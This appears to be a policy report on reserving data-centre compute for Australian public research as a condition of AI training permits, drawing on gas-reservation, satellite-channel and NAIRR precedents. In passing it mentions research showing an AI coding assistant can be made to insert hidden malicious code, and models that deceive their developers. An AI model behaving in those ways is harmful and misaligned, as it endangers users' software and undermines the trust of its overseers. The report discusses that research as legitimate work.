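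According to Piper Alderman, the parliamentary committee that suggested setting aside capacity at significant projects also lists access to computing for Australian businesses and researchers as a benefit that site developers and their tenants could provide. Telecompaper describes the set-aside as capacity reserved "for domestic use", which is broader than public-interest work. A bank's customer-service chatbot, for example, would count as domestic use but would probably not count as public-interest work. Legislators would therefore have to choose which of the two the reserve should cover.

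The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* on the consultation paper asks for merit-based access, on favourable terms, for all Australian researchers. It also asks for a levy on data centres to pay for national computing infrastructure and AI research. The academy's *Data centres alone won't make Australia an AI nation* proposes a rate of 2.5 per cent of the revenues of AI providers, hyperscalers and data-centre operators. The academy wants Australia to invest A$200 million a year in high-performance computing, and raising that amount at the proposed rate would require A$8 billion in annual revenue.

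The academy modelled its levy on those that Australian farmers pay for rural research. Farmers get much of the benefit of that research, but a data-centre operator would gain little from better reef science, so the farm levies are a better precedent for how to collect the money than for whether the charge is fair. The law would also have to avoid taxing part of the same income twice, which could happen if an operator rents a hall to a developer, the developer sells a service from it, and the levy applies to both revenues. A company that trains in Australia but sells through a foreign subsidiary might have little Australian revenue to tax.

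### The forms a reserve can take

A company can provide dedicated machines, which are particular racks that public users control at all times. Users get stable equipment and can keep sensitive data on computers that nobody else uses. However, the company has met its obligation once the machines are running, so if an allocation panel takes six months to choose projects, users lose those months. The racks may also be two generations behind by the end of a five-year permit.

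Under guaranteed hours, the company promises a quantity, say 20 million accelerator-hours a quarter, and decides which machines supply it. An accelerator-hour is one hour of running one accelerator, a chip designed for AI calculations. The company can fit public jobs around its own training, but it also has a reason to supply its oldest chips at the least convenient times, unless the rule prevents that.

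With discounted access, users pay a reduced price for the computing they use. This wastes no public money on idle machines, but it doesn't guarantee that a machine will be available. The company also sets the full price, so it can raise that price to offset the discount.

Cloud credits are vouchers for a company's computing services. They are easy to distribute in small amounts, for example to a two-person start-up. They cost the company less than their face value, and nothing if they expire unused. They are also partly marketing, because a team that builds its software around one company's cloud will probably stay as a paying customer.

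A company could instead pay into a public fund that rents or buys computing elsewhere. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to a New South Wales inquiry suggests a similar choice, in which companies would either invest in their own research and development or pay a levy for fundamental research. The fund could buy whatever hardware scientists need, but in a shortage it may find nothing to rent.

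| Form | Who bears the cost of idle time | Who bears the risk of old chips | Who bears a rise in market prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated machines | Public users | Public users, unless the company must replace the machines | The company, which gives up more rent |
| Guaranteed hours | Public users if unused hours expire; the company if they carry over | Public users, unless the rule specifies the chip | The company |
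| Discounted access | The company | Mostly the company, since users can decline old chips | Public users |
| Cloud credits | Public users, when credits expire | Mostly the company, since users can choose among its services | Public users, who get fewer hours |
| Payment in place of capacity | The public fund, if it owns or books machines in advance | The public fund if it buys machines | The public fund |

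When compute prices fall, credits buy more hours, and a company that promised a fixed number of hours spends less to meet its obligation.

Some users want a finished model rather than chips. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* proposes making American data-centre construction in Australia conditional on commitments about access to inference. For a hospital that wants to summarise patient notes, inference access is more useful than bare machines because the hospital doesn't have to build a model. It is much less useful to a team that wants to study how models work inside or train its own.

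### The terms a rule must fix

The reserve percentage needs a base, which could be power, chips or computing hours. Power is the easiest to check, and Mondaq reports that the proposed standards already sort data centres by the capacity of their grid connection. They would exempt sites below 30 megawatts and place the heaviest duties on sites above 100 megawatts or portfolios of at least 150 megawatts. But an inspector cannot tell from a power reading whether a rack holds new chips or old ones. Counting chips has a similar weakness, since it treats a worn-out accelerator the same as the latest model. Hours are closest to what users need, but the company controls how they are measured. A sensible rule would size the reserve from the site's installed power, so that it grows with the site, and convert it into annual hours on a specified class of chip. The rule should also count each chip only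 once, since otherwise the operator and its tenant could both owe a share of the same machines.

One per cent of a 100-megawatt site is 1 megawatt, enough for about 700 accelerators at 1.4 kilowatts each. That would serve many small projects, but a team that needs 2,000 closely connected chips could not easily assemble them from three sites in different states. It would be better to reserve machines at the largest sites and ask small ones for cash or credits.

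The simplest rule on chip generation is to give public users the same mix of chips that the company uses. A company might reasonably offer two hours on an older chip in place of one on a new chip, since many research jobs would run well on the older one. The allocating body should set that exchange rate by timing a few typical jobs on both, because the company would otherwise choose a rate that favors itself.

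Companies will want to be able to interrupt public jobs. A job that saves its progress every few minutes can stop and restart without losing much work, so interruptible time is a cheap way to supply a reserve, but it is useless to an emergency service that needs a forecast this afternoon. Electricity rules add to the problem. In *AI in Australia's interests*, the July 2026 speech announcing the new standards, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said large data centres would have to reduce power when needed to strengthen the grid. Australia's grid is often under most strain during heatwaves, when fire agencies also want bushfire models. The permit should therefore specify which jobs stop last.

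"Favourable terms" could mean free access, access at running cost or a modest discount. If electricity costs A$100 per megawatt-hour, running a 1.4-kilowatt accelerator for an hour costs 14 Australian cents, or about 10 US cents, a small fraction of any plausible rental price. Charging users the running cost would discourage waste without shutting out poor laboratories. A 20 per cent discount would mainly help people who could nearly afford the full price.

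Both the researchers and the company have data to protect. In its *Submission* to a Senate inquiry into AI and data centres, the Australian Academy of Science asks that researchers keep their intellectual property and be able to move their data between storage facilities without charges, waiting periods or technical barriers. Otherwise, a laboratory could get a year of free computing and then face a large bill to move its results elsewhere. In a separate *Submission* to the parliamentary committee, the academy wants the government to know which types of research data commercial centres hold. The company has valuable model weights, and hundreds of university accounts on the same network would give a thief more ways to reach them. That is a strong reason to put the public machines in a separate hall with a separate network.

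A reserve also needs staff to help its users. Genomics laboratories, for example, do not usually employ anyone who can run a job across 500 accelerators. A separate March expectation is that providers deploy engineers and researchers in Australia as part of major investments, and a permit could require providers to assign some of them to help public users. Fifty engineers at an assumed A$200,000 each would cost A$10 million a year.

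Researchers and charities usually publish or give away what they make, but a start-up keeps its profits, so free computing for start-ups is an industry subsidy. The permit holder may resent providing it to a competitor, which is one reason the company should not choose the users. It would also be tempted to favour future customers, and applicants would have to show their research plans to a possible rival. An independent panel could rank scientific proposals on merit, as panels do for telescope time, with a separate pool for start-ups and a small amount of computing held back for emergencies.

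If unused time returns to the company, the company profits whenever forms are long and support is poor. One remedy is to let unused hours carry over for a quarter, then charge the company the market price for any that remain and put the money in the research fund. The authority could excuse the company if it had offered the time properly and nobody wanted it. To enforce this, the authority would need figures on hours delivered, chip types and waiting times. In its submission to the Senate inquiry, the academy asks for measurable reporting, independent assurance and clear consequences for the March expectations generally, and a reserve would need all three.

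### A worked example

Anthropic plans to have 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in Australia, an investment that the law firm Gilbert + Tobin puts at up to US$15 billion (A$21 billion). Suppose a permit required the company to reserve 1 per cent of that capacity, or 14 megawatts. If each accelerator needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the reserve would contain 10,000 accelerators. Running for all 8,760 hours in a year, they could supply 87.6 million accelerator-hours.

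The annual market value is

value = (site power × percentage ÷ power per accelerator) × 8,760 × utilisation × hourly price,

where utilisation is the share of available hours that public users actually use. Rental prices differ widely by chip and contract, so the US$2 an hour used here is an assumption, as are the other prices in the table. With every hour in use, the reserve would be worth about US$175 million a year, or A$245 million at the exchange rate implied by the two investment figures.

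| Reserve | Utilisation | Assumed price per hour | Hours used per year | Annual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | US$2 | 87.6 million | US$175 million |
| 1% | 70% | US$2 | 61.3 million | US$123 million |
| 1% | 35% | US$2 | 30.7 million | US$61 million |
| 1% | 70% | US$1 | 61.3 million | US$61 million |
| 1% | 70% | US$4 | 61.3 million | US$245 million |
| 5% | 70% | US$2 | 306.6 million | US$613 million |

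Doubling the percentage reserved, the utilisation or the price of compute doubles the reserve's value. The government directly controls only the percentage, but it can improve utilisation with good staff and a quick application process. Ministers are more likely to announce a higher percentage, although raising utilisation from 35 to 70 per cent would give the public as much as doubling the reserve, without taking more machines from the company.

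The market value also differs from the cost to the company. If the chips would otherwise have stood idle, public use costs the company little more than electricity, about US$9 million a year for the whole reserve. If the company is very short of chips, giving up 10,000 of them could cost it more than the rental price, because it might delay a new model. The reserve is therefore most expensive to supply during a chip shortage, which is also when it is most valuable to its users and when the company will press hardest for the right to interrupt public use.

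At US$2 an hour per accelerator, the full 1.4 gigawatts would rent for about US$17.5 billion a year, more than the whole reported investment of US$15 billion. Either that figure leaves out much of the cost of the chips, or the company does not expect to fill the sites for years. In the second case, the reserve would start small. With 200 megawatts installed, 1 per cent would be 2 megawatts, or about 1,400 accelerators. Newer chips may also use more power each, so a reserve of the same size in megawatts would contain fewer of them, though each would do more work.

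A reserve of 10,000 accelerators could give 1,000 research groups ten chips each around the clock, or it could run one very large job. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the full reserve would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. A public body that controlled the whole reserve could therefore carry out a training run large enough to need a permit under some of the proposed laws, and that run should be subject to the same safety test as a company's.

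### Sharing the gains, or a hidden tax

Supporters argue that AI companies use Australian land, electricity and water, and should leave something lasting in return. The academy calls data centres an "extractive industry". A New South Wales inquiry has given that complaint some support. According to CNA's *Australia data centre inquiry finds inadequate checks, stops short of moratorium*, it found in November 2026 that planners mostly assess data centres one at a time, although their demands on power, water and infrastructure add up.

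Giving climate scientists free computing time does not help a suburb whose water supply is under pressure from a data centre. The planned national standards would deal with such costs more directly, by making data centres underwrite new power supply and pay their full share of grid connections. Once a company has covered the costs it causes, its use of land and power is a considerably weaker reason to require a compute reserve. The remaining reason is that the company receives valuable things only a government can grant, such as scarce grid capacity, a faster approval or, under a bargain permit, protection from copyright claims. A reserve is a reasonable thing to ask for in return, as a share of the gas can be for access to a gas field, though authors could fairly ask why scientists should be the ones compensated for a copyright concession.

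Critics can fairly call the reserve a hidden tax. It takes something valuable from a company for public purposes, yet it appears in no budget, and Parliament does not weigh it each year against spending on hospitals or schools. It would also add to companies' other duties. Mansour, Thomas and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Principles to Power Points*, a briefing from the law firm Clayton Utz, that the new energy and water obligations directly affect the value of data-centre projects and may delay final investment decisions.

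A small reserve would probably add little to that effect. To keep the same capacity for itself, a company subject to a 1 per cent reserve would have to build about 1 per cent more, which is likely to be less than the uncertainty in its construction budget. With a 10 per cent reserve it would have to build 11 per cent more, which could well change where it builds. The government could answer the charge of secrecy by publishing the reserve's estimated value each year alongside the budget.

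State governments could add to the burden if each demanded its own reserve. The Productivity Commission's *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions* warns against states using regulation to seize the benefits of data-centre investment at the expense of the national interest. A federal permit could guard against duplication by counting capacity supplied under a state scheme toward the national requirement.

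The best reason for a government to take computing time instead of money is that a company can sometimes supply spare capacity at 10 US cents an hour to users who would otherwise have to pay US$2. In that case, a reserve creates far more value than it costs. If the company could have used or sold the time, a cash payment, which the government can spend on anything, is usually better.

### Scarce chips and unsuitable hardware

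Hickin notes that access to powerful computing has historically been expensive and dominated by large enterprises. A reserve helps most when companies have already booked the available chips, so that even a university with a grant must wait. If plenty of chips were available, the university could use its grant to rent them.

Much of science also needs hardware other than AI accelerators. Climate and airflow simulations commonly use 64-bit numbers, which carry many digits, while the makers of AI chips devote most of each chip to fast arithmetic on much shorter numbers. Some simulation software would also need extensive rewriting before it could run on accelerators at all. Conversely, *Made in Australia*, an August 2025 policy statement from the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE), points out that the country's existing research computers are vital for science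 but were not designed for developing AI models.

This is a good argument against offering the reserve as a replacement for public supercomputers, but plenty of scientific work suits AI chips. Researchers can use them to predict protein structures, search satellite images for flood damage, or adapt an open model to Australian medical records. The parliamentary committee wants more support for adapting models whose parameters are public, and a reserve fits that aim well. The allocating body could survey demand before a permit fixes the form of the contribution. If most of the unmet need is for simulation, it could take part of the contribution in cash.

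### Dependence on foreign-owned facilities

ATSE's main objection is about ownership. It fears that if global companies build and control all the important AI facilities, Australian researchers, small businesses and public bodies will face restricted access, higher costs and little influence over standards. It gives a reservation scheme as an example of restricted access. ATSE again asked for investment in infrastructure that Australians own and manage in its *Submission to the inquiry into artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026).

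The American export controls of June 2026 strengthened this concern. The Australian Academy of Science told the committee that the controls briefly cut off Australian researchers and companies from the most advanced models. A reserve of access to an American company's model could be lost in the same way. A reserve of chips would be more secure because researchers could keep running open models on them, though an American owner of the chips would still be subject to American law.

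ATSE proposes that the government build five to seven publicly owned "AI factories", hubs with computing and data storage near universities and industry, at a cost of A$4.5 billion to A$5 billion over five years. On the assumptions in the worked example, a reserve of about 4 per cent at full utilisation would have a similar market value over the same period. The reserve would leave the public with no assets at the end of that period, while the AI factories would leave it with buildings, grid connections and trained staff. But taxpayers would carry all the risk of idle time and ageing chips, and ATSE expects full deployment to take three to five years. The factories would also still depend on imported chips, and the United States controls exports of those too.

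The two approaches are compatible, and the main risk is that the reserve will be treated as a substitute for public funding. The main federal programme for research infrastructure faces a funding cliff in 2028, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*. A treasurer looking for savings could cite the free accelerators as a reason to let the programme shrink, and researchers would then be worse off if the company left. The academy calls the committee's set-aside welcome but not enough.

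Contract terms can reduce public users' dependence on the company but not remove it. The permit could require the company to keep supplying them for a year after it stops training in Australia or loses its permit, which would give them time to finish projects and move their data. It could also give the government an option to buy the reserved machines at their depreciated value. That option would be worth more if the reserve consisted of dedicated machines in a separate hall rather than hours scattered across the company's network, and more again if the government could also take over the lease and the power supply.

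## What reserved capacity and public computing programmes have achieved

Nobody has yet tested a compute reserve as a condition of a training permit. The nearest evidence comes from gas exporters in Western Australia, which must keep some of their gas for local buyers, and from American satellite broadcasters, which must keep some channels for noncommercial use. Governments have also given researchers access to computers by building them, borrowing them or negotiating for their use.

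### Western Australia's gas reserve

Companies that export liquefied natural gas (LNG) from Western Australia must offer local buyers gas equal to 15 per cent of their LNG production. The state makes this a condition of project approval and writes the details into a contract with the company (WA Government, *Western Australian Domestic Gas Policy*, 2024). According to MinterEllison's *Western Australia's Domestic Gas Policy*, each contract requires the exporter to reserve the gas, have the plant and pipelines to deliver it, and market it in good faith. Buyers and sellers negotiate the price, and any unsold gas must stay reserved, according to JTSI (2025), the state's development department at the time. The policy therefore does not cap prices, though it can lower them by adding to local supply.

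A company can spread the 15 per cent over the life of a project instead of meeting it every year. It reports its progress each March, and the minister can respond by asking for more supply. The table uses the government's figures to the end of 2023, in petajoules (PJ), a unit of energy. The last column compares actual supply with what the company would have supplied at the contract's indicative daily rate from the January after domestic supply began. The comparison is rough because a contract may allow a slow start.

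| Project (first year of domestic supply) | Total commitment | Supplied by end of 2023 | Share of commitment | Share of supply at the indicative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waitsia (2020) | 62 PJ | 28 PJ | 45% | 128% |
| Wheatstone (2019) | 1,530 PJ | 288 PJ | 19% | 99% |
| North West Shelf (2016) | 703 PJ | 185 PJ | 26% | 80% |
| Gorgon (2017) | 2,000 PJ | 490 PJ | 25% | 75% |
| Pluto (2017) | 390 PJ | 31 PJ | 8% | 12% |

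Pluto's record is poor because its own domestic facilities can supply only about 45 terajoules a day (a terajoule is a thousandth of a petajoule), against an indicative rate of 115. The WA Government's *WA Domestic Gas Policy* also notes that Woodside, the operator, only has to market the gas where this is commercially viable.

Whether the industry has complied depends on the period measured. A parliamentary inquiry's interim report found that producers had supplied an average of 8 per cent, according to the Conservation Council of WA's *Parliamentary inquiry finds fossil fuel giants fail to meet obligations*. When the final report appeared, the producers' lobby issued the release *Inquiry finds gas industry fulfilling domestic supply requirements* (2024). Both can be right, because a company at 8 per cent today can still meet a commitment to reach 15 per cent by the time the field is empty.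 The DomGas Alliance, which represents gas users, says that Gorgon and Wheatstone owe fixed volumes rather than 15 per cent, and puts the likely completion dates at 2037 and 2039.

Local buyers have nonetheless done fairly well. The reservation agreements provide over 60 per cent of the state's domestic gas. Petroleum Australia's *Western Australia’s gas industry delivers stable supply, inquiry finds* reported the inquiry's finding that Western Australia had avoided substantial shortfalls and most of the swings in price and supply seen on Australia's east coast. This is reasonable evidence that the reserve helped, but it does not show by how much, since the two coasts also differ in their gas fields and customers. The market operator's *2024 WA Gas Statement of Opportunities* attributed part of an improved outlook to lower gas demand from nickel mines that had suspended work. It also warned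 of possible supply gaps from 2030. Bunbury Mail's *Domestic gas inquiry confronts myth of supply deficit* reported that the inquiry's interim report had called the policy "no longer fit for purpose".

Producers' complaints about investment mostly concern a stricter rule for onshore gas. In 2020 the state banned exports of gas from its pipeline network in all but exceptional circumstances, which in effect reserved all onshore production for domestic use. In September 2024 the government let new onshore projects export 20 per cent of their production until the end of 2030. A year later it told the Parliament of Western Australia (2025) that it had granted no approvals under the new allowance. The ban may not have been the main obstacle to development, or a six-year window may be too short to finance a gas field.

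Companies kept investing offshore under the 15 per cent reservation rate. Woodside committed 1,400 PJ from its Scarborough project, and in early 2026 it agreed to supply another 23 PJ in return for permission to export about 3 million more tonnes of LNG, according to Gas Processing News' *Woodside secures extra LNG export rights in exchange for more domestic supply* (2026). At roughly 54 PJ per million tonnes, the state received gas equal to about 14 per cent of the extra exports, close to its standard rate.

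Companies also care whether they can predict the reserved percentage. The inquiry proposed setting the reserve for new projects according to forecast shortages. Allens' *Major changes proposed to WA domestic gas policy* (2024) warned that this increased uncertainty, because the inquiry did not explain how the state would set the level. The WA Government (2024) decided to keep the reserve at 15 per cent for offshore projects. A compute reserve would create the same uncertainty if ministers could increase it after a company had ordered its chips.

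The gas contracts are a good model in one respect, because they require delivery equipment and active marketing as well as the gas. A compute reserve needs equivalents such as a secure network, support staff and a public invitation to apply. But averaging the quantity over the life of the project would be a serious mistake, because unused chip time is lost, whereas the gas that Pluto did not deliver in 2023 is still underground. The company could offer an extra hour later, but if the rental price of a chip halved every two years, an hour delivered four years late would be worth a quarter as much. A compute reserve should therefore set quarterly or annual quantities.

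The customers also differ. Most of the gas goes to industrial companies, which already own the equipment to burn it and can pay the market price. A right to buy computing at the market price does little for a laboratory that cannot afford that price, and even free chips are useless without suitable data.

### Satellite channels for noncommercial use

In 1992 the United States Congress required satellite television companies to reserve 4 to 7 per cent of their channel capacity for noncommercial educational or informational programmes. The U.S. Code's *Direct broadcast satellite service obligations* makes the reserve a condition of the company's authorisation, so it is a closer legal precedent than the gas contracts. The company may not interfere with the content of the programmes, but it can use a reserved channel for any purpose until a noncommercial broadcaster takes it up.

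The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set the reserved share at 4 per cent in 1998 because the satellite industry was young and a larger share might have stopped it from competing with cable, according to the FCC's *Satellite Television and Radio*. In practice, 4 per cent became the maximum. Companies that had filled their quota turned away most new applicants, and in 2009 DISH Network rejected all ten applicants, citing lack of capacity.

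The FCC's *Satellite*, which uses figures from 2009, reports that DirecTV had 23 reserved channels and DISH had 40. They included NASA's channel, university courses, Spanish-language education and the public affairs network C-SPAN. Eleven of DirecTV's channels were Christian and one was Jewish. All were eligible, but Congress had not said which kinds of education or information the public lacked most, and the companies chose the broadcasters. A permit that reserves computing for "public-interest work" without ranking the purposes could have a similar result, with most of the computing time going to well-funded organisations that find it easy to apply.

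Most broadcasters also had to pay. The law caps the price at half the direct cost of providing the channel, which excludes overheads and the income the company could have earned from a commercial channel. DISH charged 19 broadcasters $10,371 a month each, or about $124,000 a year, while most of those on DirecTV paid $6,350 a month. The companies carried a few channels that had some business value to them, such as C-SPAN, for free.

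The companies wanted "direct costs" to include building and launching the satellites, but the FCC refused. The same definition applied to computing would exclude the purchase of the chips. At the previous section's 10 US cents of electricity per accelerator-hour, the cap would be roughly 5 cents plus half of any other direct running costs. If the definition included the chips, half price could still be too much for a university. A permit should state whether direct costs include the chips, since the FCC left the actual rates to negotiation.

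It is hard to say how well the reserved channels served viewers, because too few people watched for Nielsen, the ratings company, to measure the audience, and the satellite companies do not seem to have collected figures. The channels were mostly far down the programme guide, above 9400 on DISH, and their contracts lasted a month or a year. Pat Aufderheide and Jessica Clark of American University argued that charging broadcasters while giving them nothing for staff or programmes all but guaranteed weak channels. Jose Luis Rodriguez, who founded a Latino educational network, said that the reserve let it fill "a critical gap". All three operators of the time did report reserving at least the required 4 per cent, according to the FCC's *Second Order on Reconsideration of First Report and Order* (2004).

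That order also covers the common case where a satellite's owner leases capacity to another company that sells the television service, an arrangement similar to a data centre's with its tenants. The FCC made the satellite licensee responsible because it had stronger powers over licensees, but let the licensee rely on a certificate from the lessee unless there was evidence that the lessee had not complied. If a data-centre operator holds the permit, the same method would work for a reserve on its tenant's chips.

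Satellite capacity resembles computing more than gas does, because neither unused channels nor unused computing time can be stored. But a television channel is still useful after ten years, whereas a ten-year-old AI chip is nearly useless for current work. An accelerator-hour also serves only one job, while a channel can serve millions of people at once, so a compute reserve with many users needs a quick way to choose among them repeatedly. Month-to-month access, however, would ruin a year-long research project.

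### America's National AI Research Resource

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers access to computing time, data, models and software from federal agencies and companies. By its second anniversary, it had 28 private contributors and had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. In September, NSF put the total number of projects at over 800. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is becoming permanent (Government Executive, 2026).

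Applying is fairly easy. The NAIRR Pilot (2025) accepts proposals of under three pages at any time, and at least two reviewers read each one in roughly monthly rounds. A committee matches successful proposals to machines and may grant less than requested if capacity is short. Applicants hear within three months and need another one to three weeks to get started. The committee includes people from every organisation that provides resources, including companies, but applicants who want only government machines can ask that the companies not see their proposals. A compute reserve could copy that option, since some applicants will be the permit holder's rivals or critics.

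The amount of computing is small by frontier standards. *The NAIRR Pilot*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated that the participating machines had the capacity of roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. NAIRR's AI projects received only part of the machines' time, about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. That is less than a third of the computing used by one training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the machines could have supplied it in about ten days at full speed. The 1 per cent reserve in the previous section's example would have 10,000 accelerators available all year.

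Modest allocations can still produce useful research. At UC San Diego, researchers used NAIRR time to develop a model that helps plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer. A Louisiana team showed how an attacker could make an AI coding assistant insert hidden malicious code. Cornell researchers tested whether models could untie knots in a simulated rope and found that they did worse on harder knots. None of these projects depended on training a frontier model.

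Users need technical support as well as computing hardware. In 2025 NSF paid the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center to assign an AI specialist to each of 30 NAIRR projects on one of its machines, with a support team for matters such as data transfer and security. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre in San Diego. That is $7 million a year, which is little compared with the cost of the machines. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) lists running a single national portal, training users and connecting scientific data to the computers among the centre's tasks.

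### Public computing in Britain, Europe and California

Britain's AI Research Resource is built around Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. It cost £225 million and came fully into service in July 2025, a little under two years after the government announced it. In August 2024 a new government shelved £500 million that its predecessor had promised for the resource, but five months later it adopted a target of increasing the resource's capacity twentyfold by 2030. The Australian Academy of Science cites a £1.1 billion British plan for domestic AI computing in 2026, most of which will pay for machines that researchers cannot use yet.

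Between December 2024 and October 2025, the European Union selected 19 "AI factories", centres that offer computing and expert help to researchers and companies, especially small ones. Many are attached to supercomputers that already existed or that governments had ordered, so the number of factories is a poor measure of new capacity. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The budget for buying it and running it for six years is around €500 million. JUPITER also serves climate science and other simulation work.

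California is much further behind. SB 53 also provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably within the University of California. Under the law, a consortium is to send the legislature a design by January 2027, but only if the legislature appropriates money for that work. The legislature would still have to fund construction.

### How short of computing researchers are

Public researchers cannot match the frontier companies' computing capacity, but they may not need to. A biologist adapting an open model to tissue images, for example, may need eight chips for a week. A better measure of shortage than the gap with companies would be the number of sound proposals that programmes refuse or cut for lack of capacity. NSF's published totals for NAIRR include the number of projects supported but not the number of applications, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.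 Free computing also attracts some requests that applicants would not pay for, so a long queue would somewhat overstate the need.

The evidence is stronger that researchers lack large blocks of closely connected AI chips and quick access to computing. ATSE's analysis of Australia's facilities found no national cluster in the 10,000-chip class that public researchers and industry could use, and none dedicated to training large models. ATSE also judged queues at existing facilities unsuitable for AI development, in which a team runs a trial, changes something and runs it again. ATSE wants the government to build such facilities, so it has an interest in finding shortages, but both are easy to check.

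Researchers in traditional computational science seem better served, at least in the United States. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026) reports that one physicist received 470,000 node-hours on Frontier, a government supercomputer. Each node has four accelerators, so the project received nearly 1.9 million accelerator-hours. The programme also sets aside a tenth of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorates, and made 14 such awards for 2026. A compute reserve could also set aside time for early-career researchers, because a panel that ranks proposals partly on track record will otherwise favour established laboratories.

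A shortage of skills may be as serious as a shortage of computing time. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) cites a Stanford survey in which 51 per cent of organisations named gaps in knowledge and training as an obstacle to responsible AI measures, and 45 per cent named resources or budgets. The survey concerned organisations managing the risks of AI, so it is weak evidence about university laboratories. NSF's decision to pay for specialists on 30 projects is better evidence of a skills shortage, since those teams already had computing time.

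### Voluntary deals

Companies sometimes provide computing without a legal duty to do so. Voltage Park, which rents out AI chips, pledged one million H100 hours to NAIRR, along with direct support for researchers. The hours are worth about US$2 million at US$2 an hour. They equal 114 chips running for a year, or about 1 per cent of what the example reserve would supply annually. The pledge is useful, and because it specifies the number of hours and the type of chip, anyone with the usage records can check whether the company delivered it.

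Deals with host countries are usually vaguer. In July 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, a data centre near Narvik that its partners Nscale and Aker were to build, with a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Norwegian start-ups and researchers were to have priority access, and customers elsewhere in northern Europe could use the surplus. The announcement did not specify hours, a price or a starting date for the Norwegian users, so priority access might not include a discount. There appear to be no public figures on how much time, if any, they have received.

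A government can negotiate a firmer commitment if the company still needs its approval. Western Australia got 23 PJ of gas from Woodside because the company wanted permission for specific extra exports, and the deal changed an existing state agreement. Norway's researchers would be in a stronger position with a contract that specified, for instance, five million hours a year on the site's newest chips, and the best time to ask for one is before the site has its land, power and permits.

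### Comparing the routes

A government that wants more computing for researchers could require companies to reserve capacity, impose a levy like the one the Australian Academy of Science has proposed, pay from its own budget or negotiate with individual companies. The ratings below are judgments based on the cases above, none of which tested a levy.

| Route | Speed | Reliability | Control | Who pays |
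|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reserve | Months, once the company's site is running | Good if quantities are annual; ends if the company leaves | Shared with the company, which runs the machines | The company, and the public if it gave up something in return |
| Levy | Slow at first, because it needs legislation; then depends on what is for sale | Varies with companies' revenue | The government chooses what to buy | Companies, and probably their customers |
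| Public budget | About two years for a new machine | Good once built; exposed to changes of government before then | Strongest, though the chips are imported | Taxpayers |
| Negotiated deal | Quick to announce; delivery may take years | Weak unless a contract states hours, price and dates | Mostly the company's | The company, unless the government offers a concession |

Public ownership is the best choice for work that must continue whatever happens to a foreign company, such as emergency forecasting or research on health records. Its weakness is that a public machine is easy to cancel before it is built. Reserved capacity is better for temporary demand and for large experiments that would fill a public machine for weeks. On the right terms, it also includes new chips as the company installs them, while a government that buys a supercomputer is committed to one generation of chips for about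 six years.

The routes work best together if one public body allocates all the computing time, as NAIRR does with federal and private machines. Researchers would then apply once, and the body could move their projects to public machines if a permit holder closed its site. The San Diego centre's US$7 million a year is about 6 per cent of the US$123 million that the example reserve would be worth at 70 per cent utilisation. A government should fund the staff before the reserve begins.

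## Duties to fund, share and support domestic research

A laboratory with free computing time still has to pay its staff, find people who know how to train large models, and get access to the models it wants to study. A training permit could require a company to help with all three. Proposals to "support domestic research" often treat five separate duties as one: spending money on local research, training and hiring local researchers, giving researchers access to the company's models, sharing safety findings, and sharing technical know-how. Brazil has required oil companies to pay for research since 1998. The requirement has raised a great deal of money, but Brazil has struggled to find out what the money achieved.

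### Five duties and how to check them

The clauses in the table are illustrations, and their figures only show how specific a permit would have to be.

| Duty | Possible clause | Way to measure it | Likely compliance on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on local research | Spend 1% of the annual cost of Australian sites on research in Australia, at least half of it at universities | Audited accounts, plus independent reviews of finished projects | The company relabels planned product development as research |
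| Training and hiring | Fund 100 doctoral places and employ 50 researchers who live in Australia | Number still in research posts after a year, and which models they can work on | The company counts sales engineers as researchers |
| Access to models | Give researchers whom an independent panel approves access within 30 days of a model's release, with no veto over publication | Waiting times, refusals and usage for each project | The company hands out customer accounts whose terms forbid looking for flaws |
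| Sharing safety findings | Send the AI safety institute all results of tests for dangerous capabilities within 14 days | Inspectors compare a sample of internal test records with what the institute received | The company buries bad results in thousands of pages, or runs fewer tests |
| Sharing know-how | Teach 40 public-sector engineers a year to run large training jobs | What those engineers can then do on public machines | The company gives lectures on material it has already published |

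A duty to spend is the easiest to audit, but an auditor cannot tell what the company would have spent without the permit. Money that goes to a university or an independent fund is better evidence of new research than money the company spends on its own staff. Even then, a government could cut its own grants by the same amount, leaving total funding unchanged.

A spending duty also needs a base. Brazil charges a percentage of the revenue from each oil field, but a model trained in Queensland would earn money worldwide, and nobody could say how much of it came from the Queensland site. The company's spending on its Australian sites is easier to establish. If Anthropic spent the reported US$15 billion (A$21 billion) over five years, a 1 per cent duty would raise A$42 million a year. That is more than five times the annual budget of Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the United States Studies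 Centre puts at A$7.5 million.

Hiring targets can do harm if they count only people. A developer could meet a target of 50 by recruiting the best machine-learning academics in Sydney and Melbourne, leaving their universities with fewer people to supervise students. Joint appointments and new doctoral places would reduce this problem. The target should also describe the work. Brazil's oil regulator, ANP, uses a model contract that requires each operator to have a monitoring centre in Brazil and enough staff who live there and speak Portuguese to run daily operations and respond to incidents. Those terms concern safety rather than research, but a permit could similarly require an Australian team that can evaluate the company's newest models, which a sales office could not do.

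The access researchers need depends on what they study. An ordinary account is enough to measure how a released model behaves, but a team studying why models deceive their developers may need a version without safeguards or a record of the model's internal calculations. The company could keep the weights on its own machines and let vetted researchers run experiments there. It could reasonably delay publication for a few weeks to fix a flaw, but not close a researcher's account because the results embarrassed it.

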